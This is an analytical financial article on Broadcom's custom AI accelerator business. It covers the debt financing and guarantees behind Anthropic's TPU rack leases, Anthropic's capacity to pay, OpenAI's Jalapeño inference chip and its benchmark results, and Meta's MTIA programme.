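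Later on the same call, however, Tan said of Anthropic, "We were the ones providing the compute capacity." Computing capacity requires finished and installed racks, so a company that sells only chips does not normally provide it.

A note in Broadcom's quarterly report of 9 June largely resolves the contradiction. Broadcom had signed agreements to buy AI racks containing accelerators it designed and to lease the racks to a customer. On 8 June it arranged for an investor partner to take over the purchases and leases. The report doesn't name the customer, but the date fits the $35 billion financing for Anthropic's first gigawatt.

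It appears that Broadcom sells its chips to whoever assembles the racks, the investors buy the finished racks, and Anthropic rents them from the investors. Without the investors, Broadcom would have had to buy the racks itself, including the chips it had already sold, and then wait five years to collect all the rent.

The phrase "only chips" describes Broadcom's sales better than its obligations, because Broadcom guaranteed Anthropic's lease payments to the investors and signed the lease for the next generation of TPUs itself. The June report also still listed racks, "in some cases", among Broadcom's products.

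The $21 billion of early orders was for whole racks. If Broadcom now sells only the chips for the same gigawatt, it will record less revenue, though not necessarily much less profit, because it would have earned little on other manufacturers' parts. Broadcom's recent forecasts are presumably for chips alone, so they are not directly comparable with the 2025 orders.

### The two reservations in the April notice

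Broadcom gave two caveats about the 3.5 gigawatts. Anthropic's use of the capacity was "dependent on Anthropic's continued commercial success", and the companies were still in discussions with "certain operational and financial partners", so Broadcom announced the capacity before they had settled who would pay for the racks and who would house or run them.

The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone joined Broadcom in June to finance computing for Anthropic and OpenAI. In late October, Blackstone and three banks announced a $63 billion transaction with Broadcom to finance Anthropic's capacity, with deliveries from 2027, according to AiSeek's *Broadcom filing follows a $63 billion financing plan for Anthropic AI capacity* (2026). If every gigawatt costs $35 billion, like the first, that would pay for about 1.8 gigawatts, or roughly half of the 3.5.

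The reservation about commercial success is probably a warning to Broadcom's shareholders that Anthropic might be unable to pay. It probably doesn't give Anthropic the right to cancel or to take fewer chips if its business disappoints. The same notice called the capacity "committed by Anthropic", and the prospectus has since treated the $125.2 billion as an obligation.

### Can Anthropic pay?

Anthropic usually reports its sales as a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists a run rate of more than $5 billion in September 2025 and $14 billion in February 2026. By 6 April it was above $30 billion, and more than 1,000 business customers were each spending over $1 million a year, twice as many as in February.

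Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, which is $68 billion a year. Spread evenly over five years, the Broadcom lease costs about $25 billion a year:

- against the April run rate of $30 billion: 83% of revenue
- against the third-quarter pace of $68 billion: 37% of revenue

Anthropic was counting on growth when it signed the lease, and so far it has grown. The lease would still add heavily to its costs. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, mostly for research and development, according to Downing (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. That was already more than half of its $16.3 billion in revenue.

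Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). It was close to breaking even, but had no operating profit to put towards new rent of more than $6 billion a quarter. Quarterly revenue growth had slowed from 144% to 47%. Even 47% a quarter would more than quadruple revenue in a year, so Anthropic could cover the lease with much slower growth, provided its other costs rose more slowly than revenue.

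The difficulty is Anthropic's other costs, which include minimum payments it must make to three cloud companies even if it doesn't use their capacity. Anthropic disclosed these minimums in its amended prospectus of 2 November. They are $121.3 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). The payments come due only as the companies provide the capacity.

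With the Broadcom lease, these contracts total about $401 billion, nearly six years of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate. The payments are spread over many years (the Amazon agreement lasts ten), but Anthropic can't cut its spending at one supplier to pay another. Fortune puts all of Anthropic's future commitments at about $895 billion.

Cloud companies that resell Claude keep part of the price, so some of the revenue also never reaches Anthropic's computing suppliers. Futurum expected regulators and investors to examine whether Anthropic should count these sales in full or only its own share. If it counts them in full, the percentages above understate the burden of the lease.

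The extra 10 gigawatts that Tan forecasts for 2028 would be much harder for Anthropic to pay for. If the $125.2 billion pays for between 3.5 and 5 gigawatts, renting a gigawatt of chips costs between $5 billion and $7 billion a year. At those prices, 16 gigawatts would cost between $80 billion and $115 billion a year. That is more than Anthropic currently earns, and it would also have to pay for buildings, electricity, staff and other suppliers. The lease is too small to include the extra 10 gigawatts, so Tan's forecast seems to depend on contracts that Anthropic had not disclosed or not yet signed when he made it.

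### The Broadcom terms in Anthropic's prospectus

Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes, a form of debt, in place of cash. The contract took effect on 31 March 2026, a week before the April notice. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found the terms among the contracts that Anthropic filed on 26 October. Anthropic can use the notes only for the quarterly fees on its Broadcom lease and cannot draw the money as cash. If it used the notes in full, it would still have to pay about $83 billion in cash over the five years, or about $17 billion a year.

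The notes carry interest of 9% a year, which Anthropic adds to the debt each quarter instead of paying it. A $1 billion rent payment covered by notes would become a debt of about $1.56 billion after five years. The rate is 13% for notes issued during what the contract calls a Breach Period, and the same payment would then grow to about $1.90 billion. The notes can convert into Anthropic shares, and Broadcom can name a financing partner for the arrangement. Anthropic did not expect to sell any notes before its listing.

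Critics see this as an example of the circular spending that has worried investors about AI more generally, since Broadcom would be lending a customer money to rent chips that Broadcom itself sells. Robert Leitao, a managing partner at Rothschild & Co, told Reuters that a great deal of financing now depends on just two companies earning enough revenue. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that Broadcom's double role as supplier and financier creates potential conflicts of interest, and that Broadcom's decisions on prices and hardware could affect how much computing power Anthropic can obtain.

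Anthropic also put cash into a restricted account in April as security for Broadcom, and may have to add more. If Anthropic misses certain payments or breaks certain other terms, a large part of the remaining rent could become due immediately, and it might not be able to use the notes to pay it. The notes could carry Anthropic through a year when its rent grows faster than its revenue, but they offer much less protection if its business gets into serious trouble.

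## How outside lenders pay for the chips

Anthropic pays for its chips over five years, but the companies that make the chips and assemble the racks expect payment on delivery, so someone has to cover the cost in the meantime. In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment in American computing infrastructure, when its revenue was running below $9 billion a year, according to *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a case study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Chips and data centres take so long to arrive that a developer has to order them based on revenue it expects years later.

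Anthropic would find it hard to borrow that much on its own, because lenders like a long record of steady income and Anthropic has been growing very fast for only a short time. Broadcom has such a record, but it needs its cash to pay suppliers. By 3 May 2026 it had made binding commitments to buy $128 billion of goods and services, mostly inventory and nearly all for fiscal 2027 and 2028. Its operations generated $10.5 billion of cash in the quarter that ended that day. If Broadcom also had to pay for the racks, it would soon have to borrow heavily itself.

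### The AI XPV Platform

On 9 June 2026 Broadcom (2026) announced the AI XPV Platform, with Apollo and Blackstone's credit and insurance business as its first anchor investors. (Some transcripts of Broadcom's calls wrongly have "XPU".) The platform is meant to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing through 2028 for AI developers including Anthropic and OpenAI. Tan expects to supply close to that amount to the two companies by then.

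The partners committed money only to the first deal, which was worth $35 billion and covered a little more than 1 gigawatt. At the same price, 20 gigawatts would cost $700 billion, or about 30% of all the money Apollo and Blackstone managed for clients at the time. The platform therefore needs many other lenders. Won Kim, who runs corporate development at Broadcom, said in Apollo's announcement (2026) that demand was growing "faster than traditional capital markets can accommodate".

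### Following the first $35 billion

The special-purpose vehicle that owns Anthropic's racks borrows the purchase price from investors, who are relying on Anthropic's promise to lease the racks for five years. The vehicle uses the rent to pay interest and repay the debt. It owns only the racks and the lease, so lenders know exactly what they have a claim on.

Funds managed by Apollo led the lending, together with Blackstone and several large banks. They divided the debt into three parts, called tranches, which add up to $34.5 billion:

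| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Supported by Broadcom |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | no |

If the vehicle runs short of money, it has to repay the two senior tranches, A1 and A2, before B. Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, also reported that Broadcom was backing only A1 and A2.

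The lenders pay out the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, so the debt never gets far ahead of the equipment that secures it. According to Epoch AI, the lenders expected to pay out around $24 billion by summer 2027. That looks slower than the timetable Tan gave in September, in which Anthropic would get a full gigawatt of Ironwood in 2026. The lenders may be paying some time after installation, or the deal may include racks beyond Tan's gigawatt.

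Broadcom books its revenue when the chips pass to the buyer, presumably the vehicle or the company that assembles its racks. It can therefore report a sale in fiscal 2026 or 2027 and still be liable for Anthropic's rent on the same chips in 2031. If Broadcom had leased out the racks itself, it might have had to spread the revenue over five years, depending on how its accountants classified the lease.

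Separate loans pay for the buildings. Five project companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres with room for 1.43 gigawatts of computing equipment. Fluidstack, which develops and operates such sites, will rent the space and provide it to Anthropic. In this case, Google has agreed to bear part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. At one of the sites, Lake Mariner, the developer TeraWulf borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75%. If Fluidstack misses rent there, Google can either cover it and take over the lease or pay a termination fee that goes towards the debt. In exchange for its backing, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares. The debt on the buildings is about $10.6 billion per gigawatt, less than a third of the debt per gigawatt on the racks.

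### What happens if Anthropic stops paying

If there is a default, Broadcom must either take over the lease, paying the rent itself and finding another user for the racks, or arrange a sale. The A1 and A2 lenders are repaid first from the proceeds of a sale. If they are still owed money, Broadcom must pay the difference, up to $29 billion. The B lenders get whatever is left from the sale after the A1 and A2 lenders are repaid in full.

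The following figures, in billions of dollars, are an illustration with invented resale prices. They assume that all the racks have arrived and that the vehicle repays every tranche evenly over five years, with no interest or fees.

| Anthropic stops paying | A1 and A2 still owed | B still owed | Racks sell for | Broadcom pays | B lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| before any repayment | 30 | 4.5 | 15 | 15 | 4.5 |
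| after two years | 18 | 2.7 | 8 | 10 | 2.7 |
| after two years | 18 | 2.7 | 19 | 0 | 1.7 |

The amount Broadcom would owe depends mostly on what the racks are worth. If they sold for $8 billion after two years, Broadcom would owe $10 billion, nearly as much cash as its operations generated in the quarter to early May, but it would owe nothing if they sold for $19 billion. If the racks were worthless before any repayment, Broadcom would owe the full $29 billion and the senior lenders would lose the remaining $1 billion.

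Resale prices would probably be lowest if Anthropic failed because demand for AI had collapsed. Other developers would be trying to sell chips too, and Broadcom could least afford low prices then because its own sales would be falling. If Anthropic instead lost its customers to a competitor, that competitor might want the racks. TPUs are harder to resell than Nvidia's GPUs because fewer companies have software that runs on them, though Google would be an obvious buyer. The racks in this deal also contain Ironwood chips, which already have a successor.

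### The $63 billion financing and the talks about OpenAI

By late August Broadcom was seeking more than $60 billion of further debt for chips for Anthropic and others, and was talking to Apollo and Blackstone, according to *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips* (Dina, 2026). In early October banks began inviting other lenders to share in $42 billion of senior debt. Blackstone was leading a separate $18 billion of junior debt and had promised half of it from its own funds. These figures come from Bloomberg, as reported by 龙 on a Chinese financial news site in *博通拟为OpenAI筹集300亿美元债务融资，AI算力扩张加速转向杠杆化*.

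The final amount, announced on 26 October, was $63 billion. KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* described the deal as one of the largest debt deals connected with the AI buildout. A new special-purpose vehicle will buy Broadcom's accelerators and networking products and lease them out, as the first one does. According to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026), the three banks are arranging the first-lien debt, which has first claim on the equipment. Blackstone alone is providing the "committed portion" of the second-lien debt, whose claim ranks second. The wording suggests that some of the second-lien debt did not yet have a committed lender.

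Apollo, which led the June deal, was not among the lead partners in October, and Broadcom did not present the new financing as part of the AI XPV Platform. The platform seems to be more a plan for a series of deals, each with its own lenders, than a standing pool of money.

In June Broadcom guaranteed Anthropic's lease payments, but in October it promised "residual value support" for an amount equal to the first-lien debt. An ordinary residual value guarantee protects the owner of leased equipment against a fall in its price. If the owner counts on racks being worth $10 billion at the end of a lease and they sell for only $4 billion, a guarantor that had promised the full $10 billion would owe $6 billion, even if the customer had paid all its rent. Broadcom could therefore lose money if newer chips made these obsolete, even if Anthropic never defaulted.

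Broadcom has not publicly explained when its support would apply. An ordinary guarantee of this kind would cover much less than the whole loan, because the rent repays much of it before the lease ends. Support equal to all of the first-lien debt looks more like protection for the lenders throughout the lease, including after an early default.

The $42 billion of senior debt that the banks were offering in October is separate from the $42 billion of notes that Anthropic may use to pay its rent, although the amounts happen to match. The vehicle is the borrower on the senior debt, while Anthropic itself would owe the notes. If Anthropic paid a quarter's rent in notes, the vehicle would still need cash for its lenders, and Broadcom or its financing partner would presumably have to provide it.

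In early October, Broadcom was still in preliminary talks about financing chips for OpenAI. According to Bloomberg's sources, as relayed by 龙, about $30 billion of debt would pay for the custom chips the two companies are developing together. No formal process had started, and the sources warned that the plan could change. Other large chip buyers were approaching lenders at the same time. Oracle was negotiating with Apollo and Goldman Sachs, and SpaceX wanted $40 billion for Nvidia chips.

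### How large is Broadcom's guarantee?

On the June earnings call, Tan denied that Broadcom's chips were a "backstop". Within days, on 8 June, Broadcom signed an agreement for the customer's lease obligations that it calls a "backstop agreement" in its quarterly report. His denial was wrong as a description of the financing that followed, though he may have meant something narrower, and Broadcom had not yet signed the agreement when he spoke. He must still have known that some such guarantee was likely, because companies don't negotiate a $35 billion financing in a few days.

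The maximum amounts of Broadcom's guarantees are hard to reconcile with its chief financial officer's reference in September to "modest residual value guarantees". The June guarantee's maximum of $29 billion equals 43% of the $66.7 billion that Broadcom owed its own lenders in early May. If the first-lien debt in the October deal stayed at $42 billion, the maximums of the two guarantees total $71 billion, more than all of that borrowing.

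The word makes more sense if it refers to the expected loss. If Anthropic had a 5% chance of defaulting at the worst moment, and Broadcom could recover 50% of its $29 billion exposure by selling or reusing the racks, the expected loss would be about $0.7 billion. Both percentages are invented. The two guarantees should also peak at different times. Broadcom's exposure under the June agreement grows as racks arrive and shrinks as Anthropic pays rent, so it should be falling before many of the October deal's racks arrive.

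Epoch AI described Broadcom as "conditionally supporting much of the financing if Anthropic stops paying", which fits the quarterly report better than either manager's phrase. The support is conditional, but it covers $30 billion of the $34.5 billion, except for the last billion, which is above the cap. The credit rating agency S&P Global Ratings called the guarantee a "debt-like obligation" with a "modestly negative impact" on Broadcom's credit, according to Newsquawk's *Broadcom (AVGO) reportedly backs a USD 35bln AI chip order*.

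### Is Broadcom financing its own demand?

Campbell and Pau, reporters at The Information, called the June deal a risky move by Broadcom to boost demand for its chips. They wrote that Nvidia had used similar methods to speed up its own sales, but that Broadcom does not have Nvidia's financial resources. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, told Reuters that Nvidia was committing a massive amount of its balance sheet and that Broadcom was "having to follow suit", according to KSL.

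When a supplier backs its customers' financing, its sales may stop being good evidence of what those customers can afford. If Anthropic can order another gigawatt only because of Broadcom's credit, Broadcom's revenue rises when it takes on more risk, whether or not Anthropic's business justifies the order. If Anthropic later failed, Broadcom would lose its expected largest XPU customer and have to pay on the guarantees in the same year.

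Most of the June debt gives only weak support to the usual defense of this financing, which is that outside investors provide the money and judge the risk themselves. Tan said in October that the $63 billion deal "validates that there is capital available to finance such growth". But lenders who bought A1 and A2 mainly had to judge whether Broadcom would pay, and Broadcom's credit was never much in doubt. Only the B lenders, who provided 13% of the money, relied on Anthropic and the resale value of the racks.

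The October deal is better evidence for Tan than the June deal. If Broadcom supports $42 billion of the $63 billion in debt, a third of the debt is without its backing, a much larger share than in June. Blackstone put $9 billion of its own money into that part. It has also done business with Broadcom since June, but that would be a poor reason to risk so much.

The B lenders demanded an interest rate 2.75 percentage points higher than the A2 lenders did. Epoch AI treats this difference as the most that Broadcom's support can be worth to Anthropic, because A2 also gets repaid first, which would lower its rate even without that support.

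- 2.75% of $24 billion = $660 million a year when the whole A2 tranche is outstanding
- if the vehicle repays A2 evenly over five years, about $2 billion in total

That is about 8% of the money borrowed through A2, comparable to a supplier's discount, and Anthropic would very likely still have bought the chips without it. But the calculation assumes that investors would have lent the same $24 billion at 8.5% without Broadcom's support. They may not have been willing to lend that much at any reasonable rate, in which case the support made part of the order possible. Critics and defenders of these deals disagree mainly about whether investors would have lent that much, which can't be resolved from the published terms. Either way, Anthropic's revenue was growing very fast while the investors were deciding, so Broadcom's support cannot account for all of the demand.

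Epoch AI concluded from the case that financing was unlikely to limit AI computing in the near future. Investors lent nearly $50 billion for chips and buildings, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue took off. The $63 billion deal two months later supports that conclusion. But Broadcom and Google had to back the debt that Epoch AI studied with their own credit, and they can't do so without limit. If Broadcom supported the same proportion of $700 billion as it did in June, its guarantees would total nearly $590 billion, though never all at once, because Anthropic would be paying off the early leases while Broadcom signed new ones. Guarantees on anything like that scale would damage Broadcom's credit rating. To finance all 20 gigawatts, Broadcom will probably need lenders to take a growing share of the risk, as they appear to have done in October.

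## Chips for OpenAI, Meta and two unnamed customers

Besides Google and Anthropic, Broadcom has four XPU customers: OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT; Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram; and two companies it has not named. Contracts or purchase orders cover part of this business. The rest is what Broadcom expects to sell. The table separates the two, using Tan's statements on the June and September earnings calls:

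| Customer | Contract or order | Expectation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.3 gigawatts in 2027 | more than 5 gigawatts in 2028; 10 gigawatts in all by the end of 2029 |
| Meta | 1 gigawatt, with deliveries from the second half of 2027 | 3 gigawatts through 2028 |
| Two unnamed companies | $6 billion of purchase orders | first shipments in late 2026, more in 2027 |

### The agreement with OpenAI

OpenAI and Broadcom announced on 13 October 2025 that they would deploy 10 gigawatts of custom accelerators. OpenAI would design the chips and the systems around them, while Broadcom would help develop and deploy them and supply the network (Broadcom, 2025). The companies planned to install the first racks in the second half of 2026 and the last by the end of 2029.

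OpenAI and Broadcom already had agreements to develop and supply the chips, but they had signed only a term sheet for the racks. A term sheet sets out the main points of a deal and usually leaves the binding contract for later. In December 2025, Broadcom's management called the 10 gigawatts a directional agreement that would contribute little in 2026, according to Dolphin Research's summary of the earnings call.

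Part of the plan was firmer by June 2026, when Tan spoke of a "contractual commitment" to deploy 1.3 gigawatts in 2027, according to MarketBeat. He did not say whether this obliges OpenAI to buy the chips, Broadcom to deliver them, or both. He also did not call the other 8.7 gigawatts contractual.

### How Jalapeño works

The two companies presented the first chip, Jalapeño, on 24 June 2026. OpenAI (2026) described it as a completely new design for running both its own and other developers' large language models. Broadcom turned OpenAI's design into silicon, and Celestica, a contract manufacturer of electronics, worked on the boards and racks. TSMC makes the chip in a 3-nanometre process, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*. OpenAI did not design Jalapeño for training, so the company still depends on Nvidia and others for that work, as Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers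 spicy performance* (2026) pointed out.

OpenAI says the project took nine months from initial design to tape-out, which it believes is a record for such an advanced chip. That count excludes earlier work, since it began when engineers started writing the detailed description of the chip's logic, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report from a chip industry conference. In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) estimate that about 16 months passed between the first hiring and the tape-out in November 2025, which they still consider extremely fast. OpenAI gives its own AI models some of the credit, and says they helped make the chip's matrix multiplication unit about 10% smaller.

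A language model handles a request in two phases. During prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, and its speed usually depends on how fast it can do arithmetic. During decode, it produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and memory bandwidth matters more. Some operators assign the phases to separate groups of chips. OpenAI runs both on the same chips, because the balance between long prompts and long answers keeps changing and a chip in the wrong group would sit idle. Using the same chips also avoids sending the stored record of the conversation from one group to the other. The drawback is that each phase leaves some circuits in every chip unused, though the chip can switch them off. Shan and colleagues noted that separate groups can still work better when demand is large and predictable.

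Jalapeño's designers also tried to shorten the distance that data travels inside the chip. They divided the processor cores into groups and the memory into slices, and each group reads mainly from its own nearby slice. A dedicated network combines results from different slices. In a GPU, memory requests pass through a more complicated shared system, and the arithmetic units often have to wait for data. Jalapeño can avoid such waits only if it fetches data before the cores need it, which is hard to program well. OpenAI uses Codex, its AI coding tool, to search for good fetching patterns.

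Each chip has 216 gibibytes (about 232 gigabytes) of HBM4, a newer generation of high-bandwidth memory than the TPUs use. TrendForce's *OpenAI Debuts Jalapeño AI Inference Chip, with Samsung Reportedly Supplying HBM4* (2026) describes six memory stacks beside one compute die. The chip can read 15.4 terabytes a second from memory and perform 13.4 petaflops of low-precision arithmetic, or about 870 operations for each byte it reads. The TPU 8i performs about 1,170 and Nvidia's Rubin about 2,270, so OpenAI has emphasized memory bandwidth even more than Google did. Jalapeño has 70% of Rubin's bandwidth and is rated at 700 watts, compared with at least 1,800 for Rubin.

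### OpenAI's test results

OpenAI published its first measurements of Jalapeño on 25 August 2026 in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*. The tests used InferenceX, a public benchmark run by SemiAnalysis, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. They compared Jalapeño with two systems from Blackwell, the Nvidia generation before Rubin. OpenAI divided each system's throughput, the number of tokens it processes per second, by the rated power of its accelerators. In each pair of figures, Jalapeño's is listed first.

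| Model | Nvidia system | Peak tokens a second per kilowatt | Ratio | Shortest time for a full answer (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 85,448 / 44,960 | 1.9 | 1.03 / 1.80 |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 19,641 / 11,781 | 1.7 | 1.65 / 5.99 |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 18,195 / 11,862 | 1.5 | 1.56 / 5.31 |

Jalapeño's best throughput and answer times appear to come from different settings. A system reaches its peak throughput by serving many users together, but each user then waits longer than when it serves only a few. An operator therefore can't get both at once.

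OpenAI also reported that Jalapeño had 54 to 104 times the throughput of the Nvidia systems at the fastest token speed those systems could reach. The comparison shows that Jalapeño can give many users very fast answers, but the Nvidia systems were serving very few users at that speed, and few operators would run them that way.

Measuring throughput per watt favours a chip with a low power rating. OpenAI has good reason to use this measure, because electricity limits how much computing it can install, but Jalapeño's results per chip are less impressive. On DeepSeek R1, one Jalapeño processes about 13,700 tokens a second at its peak, and one GB300 GPU about 16,500. On Kimi K2.5, Jalapeño has about 77% of the GB300's throughput, while on the smallest model it is about 11% ahead of the GB200.

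The rated power also covers only the accelerators, not the host processors, switches and other parts that use electricity. Shan and colleagues calculated throughput per megawatt of total installation power and still found Jalapeño ahead of Blackwell in almost every setting.

Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, could have improved the Nvidia chips' results in the main comparison. OpenAI tested this on DeepSeek R1. When only the GB300 used the technique, Jalapeño's lead in peak throughput per kilowatt fell from 1.7 times to 1.5 times, and its answers still took less than half as long as the GB300's, according to ServeTheHome.

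Shan and colleagues watched the InferenceX runs in OpenAI's laboratory and confirmed that answers produced on Jalapeño were about as accurate as those produced on Nvidia's chips for a set of school mathematics problems. But OpenAI supplied all the performance figures, and the analysts had not seen results from AgentX, their newer benchmark, which simulates AI agents working through long tasks. These tasks put more strain on the software that stores and reuses earlier parts of a conversation. OpenAI says Jalapeño's advantage was larger on its own most advanced models, but gave no figures.

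Blackwell is also easy to beat for a chip that OpenAI will deploy mostly in 2027. Shan and colleagues considered Rubin a fairer comparison because it also uses HBM4 and was already beginning to reach customers in August. They found that Jalapeño still produced more output per megawatt than Rubin did in results that Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave published in July. The software for both chips was at an early stage, so Rubin could still come out ahead.

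### Does Jalapeño cost half as much as a GPU?

Tan said on the September call that a custom chip such as Jalapeño could match GPUs "at half the cost", and later said less than half, according to Statementdog. He did not say whether he meant the price of the hardware or the cost of producing each token.

On hardware prices, Tan relied on a calculation by Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein, who had divided Broadcom's revenue forecasts by the gigawatts its customers were planning. Rasgon got $11 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt and contrasted this with the figure of about $40 billion that competitors had suggested. Tan replied that Rasgon had made his point exactly.

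The two figures probably measure different things. Broadcom's revenue covers only its own products, while a buyer also needs host computers, racks, cabling and assembly. Investors raised $35 billion for Anthropic's TPU racks, which paid for a little more than a gigawatt. That is much closer to $40 billion per gigawatt than Rasgon's figure is. Tan also doubted that customers would have every planned gigawatt ready in time. If the same revenue comes from fewer gigawatts, Broadcom's revenue per gigawatt is higher than Rasgon calculated. Jalapeño racks may be cheaper than TPU racks, but neither OpenAI nor Broadcom has published a price.

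Cost per token is a better test than chip price because a cheaper chip may also do less work. If a Jalapeño cost half as much as a Blackwell GPU, its hardware cost per token would be 45% to 65% of the GPU's, based on OpenAI's results. Tan's claim is therefore plausible against Blackwell if the price is about half.

The published evidence does not support him when Jalapeño is compared with Rubin. Shan and colleagues estimated that the two systems produced almost the same number of output tokens per dollar, based on the total cost of owning and running them. However, only Rubin's results used speculative decoding, which the analysts estimate cuts the cost per token to between a third and a fifth of what it would otherwise be. If OpenAI got the same benefit, Jalapeño's cost per token would be well below half of Rubin's.

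OpenAI's DeepSeek test suggests that the benefit of speculative decoding depends heavily on the setting. Jalapeño's lead over the GB300 fell from 1.7 times to 1.5 times, which implies that speculative decoding raised the GB300's peak throughput by only about 13%. The technique helps more when a system serves fewer users at higher speed. Jalapeño could therefore become much cheaper than Rubin for fast, interactive answers while saving far less on bulk work.

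Shan and colleagues attribute part of the saving to Broadcom's profit margins, which are lower than Nvidia's. But OpenAI also has to pay for the design team and for software that Nvidia's customers largely get with their chips. TechInsights expects Jalapeño to strengthen OpenAI's position in negotiations with Nvidia, which could lower the price of the GPUs OpenAI still buys.

### The schedule from 1.3 to 10 gigawatts

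Broadcom shipped Jalapeño to OpenAI in the quarter that ended in early August 2026, according to Tan. These shipments were probably small. In late August, OpenAI was still completing its checks for mass production, and a revised version of the chip with about 25% better performance per watt was still in the factory. OpenAI planned to start using Jalapeño in its data centres by the end of the year, in what Axios described as a limited number of systems.

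The power needs of the racks allow an estimate of how many chips the 1.3 gigawatts would take. According to Shan and colleagues, 128 chips and the computers that control them fill two racks, which together draw roughly 160 kilowatts:

- 160,000 watts ÷ 128 chips = 1,250 watts per chip
- 1.3 gigawatts ÷ 1,250 watts ≈ 1 million chips

The number would be somewhat lower if the 1.3 gigawatts also has to cover cooling. Shan and colleagues expected production to rise gradually during 2027, with most of the output coming at the end of the year. OpenAI would be unlikely to install December's chips before 2028, so it may have less than 1.3 gigawatts running by the end of 2027 even if Broadcom delivers everything on time. Broadcom would also book November and December sales in fiscal 2028.

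OpenAI may not have to buy all the chips itself. The Decoder reported that Microsoft was expected to take 40% of them, and the June announcement named Microsoft as a data-centre partner. OpenAI will probably need outside financing for its own share, which Broadcom was discussing with lenders in October.

Tan said in September that Broadcom had "line of sight" for OpenAI to deploy a much larger amount in 2028, more than 5 gigawatts of Jalapeño and its successor. The successor was approaching tape-out, and OpenAI wants it to do more work per watt. The companies are also developing a third chip, which should make fast answers cheaper.

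If the second chip followed the same timetable as Jalapeño, most of its output would arrive about two years after tape-out, in late 2028 or later. Jalapeño would then have to provide much of the 5 gigawatts, unless the companies increased production of the second chip faster. They might manage that, since they will already have working software and experience with the racks.

For 2029, the remainder is:

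- 10 gigawatts − 1.3 in 2027 − 5 in 2028 = 3.7 gigawatts

Any capacity installed in 2026, or beyond 5 gigawatts in 2028, would reduce the amount OpenAI needs to install in 2029. OpenAI could reach the target while installing less in 2029 than in 2028. The difficult year is 2028, when Broadcom expects deployments to rise almost fourfold. If OpenAI installed only 2.5 gigawatts that year, it would need 6.2 gigawatts in 2029. The contractual commitment Tan described covers 13% of the target, and the joint release gave no penalty for missing the target.

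### Meta's MTIA accelerators

Meta calls its chips MTIA, for Meta Training and Inference Accelerator. Despite the name, Meta (2026) describes MTIA as a chip for inference and recommendation. Recommendation models determine which posts, videos and advertisements each user sees. Google added SparseCores to its TPUs for this kind of work.

At a conference on 4 March 2026, Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, said that the company had deployed its own MTIA chips most widely in ranking and recommendation, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Plans to Develop Custom Chips to Train Its AI Models* (2026). Meta also planned to develop chips for training.

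Meta introduced the first MTIA chip in 2023 and four new versions in March 2026, according to TechSpot. It also has agreements for several gigawatts of GPUs from AMD and Nvidia. Meta calls this a portfolio approach, in which it matches each kind of work to the most suitable chip. Broadcom's chips therefore compete with GPUs for each new kind of work at Meta.

On 14 April 2026, Meta and Broadcom announced that they would develop several more generations of MTIA together. Bloomberg's *Meta, Broadcom Deepen Ties on Chips; Tan Departs Meta Board* (2026) reported a commitment to develop chips providing more than 1 gigawatt of computing. Tan had been a director of Meta, one of Broadcom's large customers. The companies said he would leave the board when his term ended.

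By June, Broadcom had an order from Meta, which is a stronger commitment than the earlier one to develop chips. Tan said this first order was for 1 gigawatt, including networking chips, with deliveries from the second half of 2027. He expected 3 gigawatts in total by the end of 2028, so in June Meta had yet to order about 2 gigawatts.

In September, Tan added that Broadcom would deliver three generations of MTIA by the end of 2027. He repeated the figure of 3 gigawatts through 2028, calling it a "line of sight". He expected the first production shipments in the quarter that ended on 1 November 2026, several months before deliveries on the 1-gigawatt order were due to begin. Most likely, the autumn shipments are smaller numbers of an earlier generation and the large order is for a later one. Designing three chips in such a short time lets Meta adapt them as its models change, but it gives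 Broadcom less time to sell each design.

### Was the Meta programme in trouble?

Before the April agreement, the press had reported that Meta's work on its own chips was slowing. Tan rejected those reports on the 4 March earnings call, saying that the MTIA roadmap was "alive and well" and that Broadcom was already shipping the chips, according to CNBC as cited by TrendForce.

The new agreement followed within six weeks and the 1-gigawatt order by early June. Both support Tan's denial, because a company abandoning its chip programme would be unlikely to order a gigawatt of chips. They don't rule out earlier delays or cancelled designs. Tan's statement in March that chips were "already shipping" also seems to conflict with his September forecast that production shipments were still to come, unless he was talking about different generations.

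In late August, Shan and colleagues still counted Meta among the companies whose custom AI chips had made little progress despite years of work. They mentioned Meta only in passing, in an article about OpenAI, and did not explain the judgement. It is hard to reconcile with Li's account of chips already at work in ranking and recommendation, but it makes more sense for large language models, the subject of the article. Meta's large GPU purchases also suggest that MTIA can't yet do much of the work for those models.

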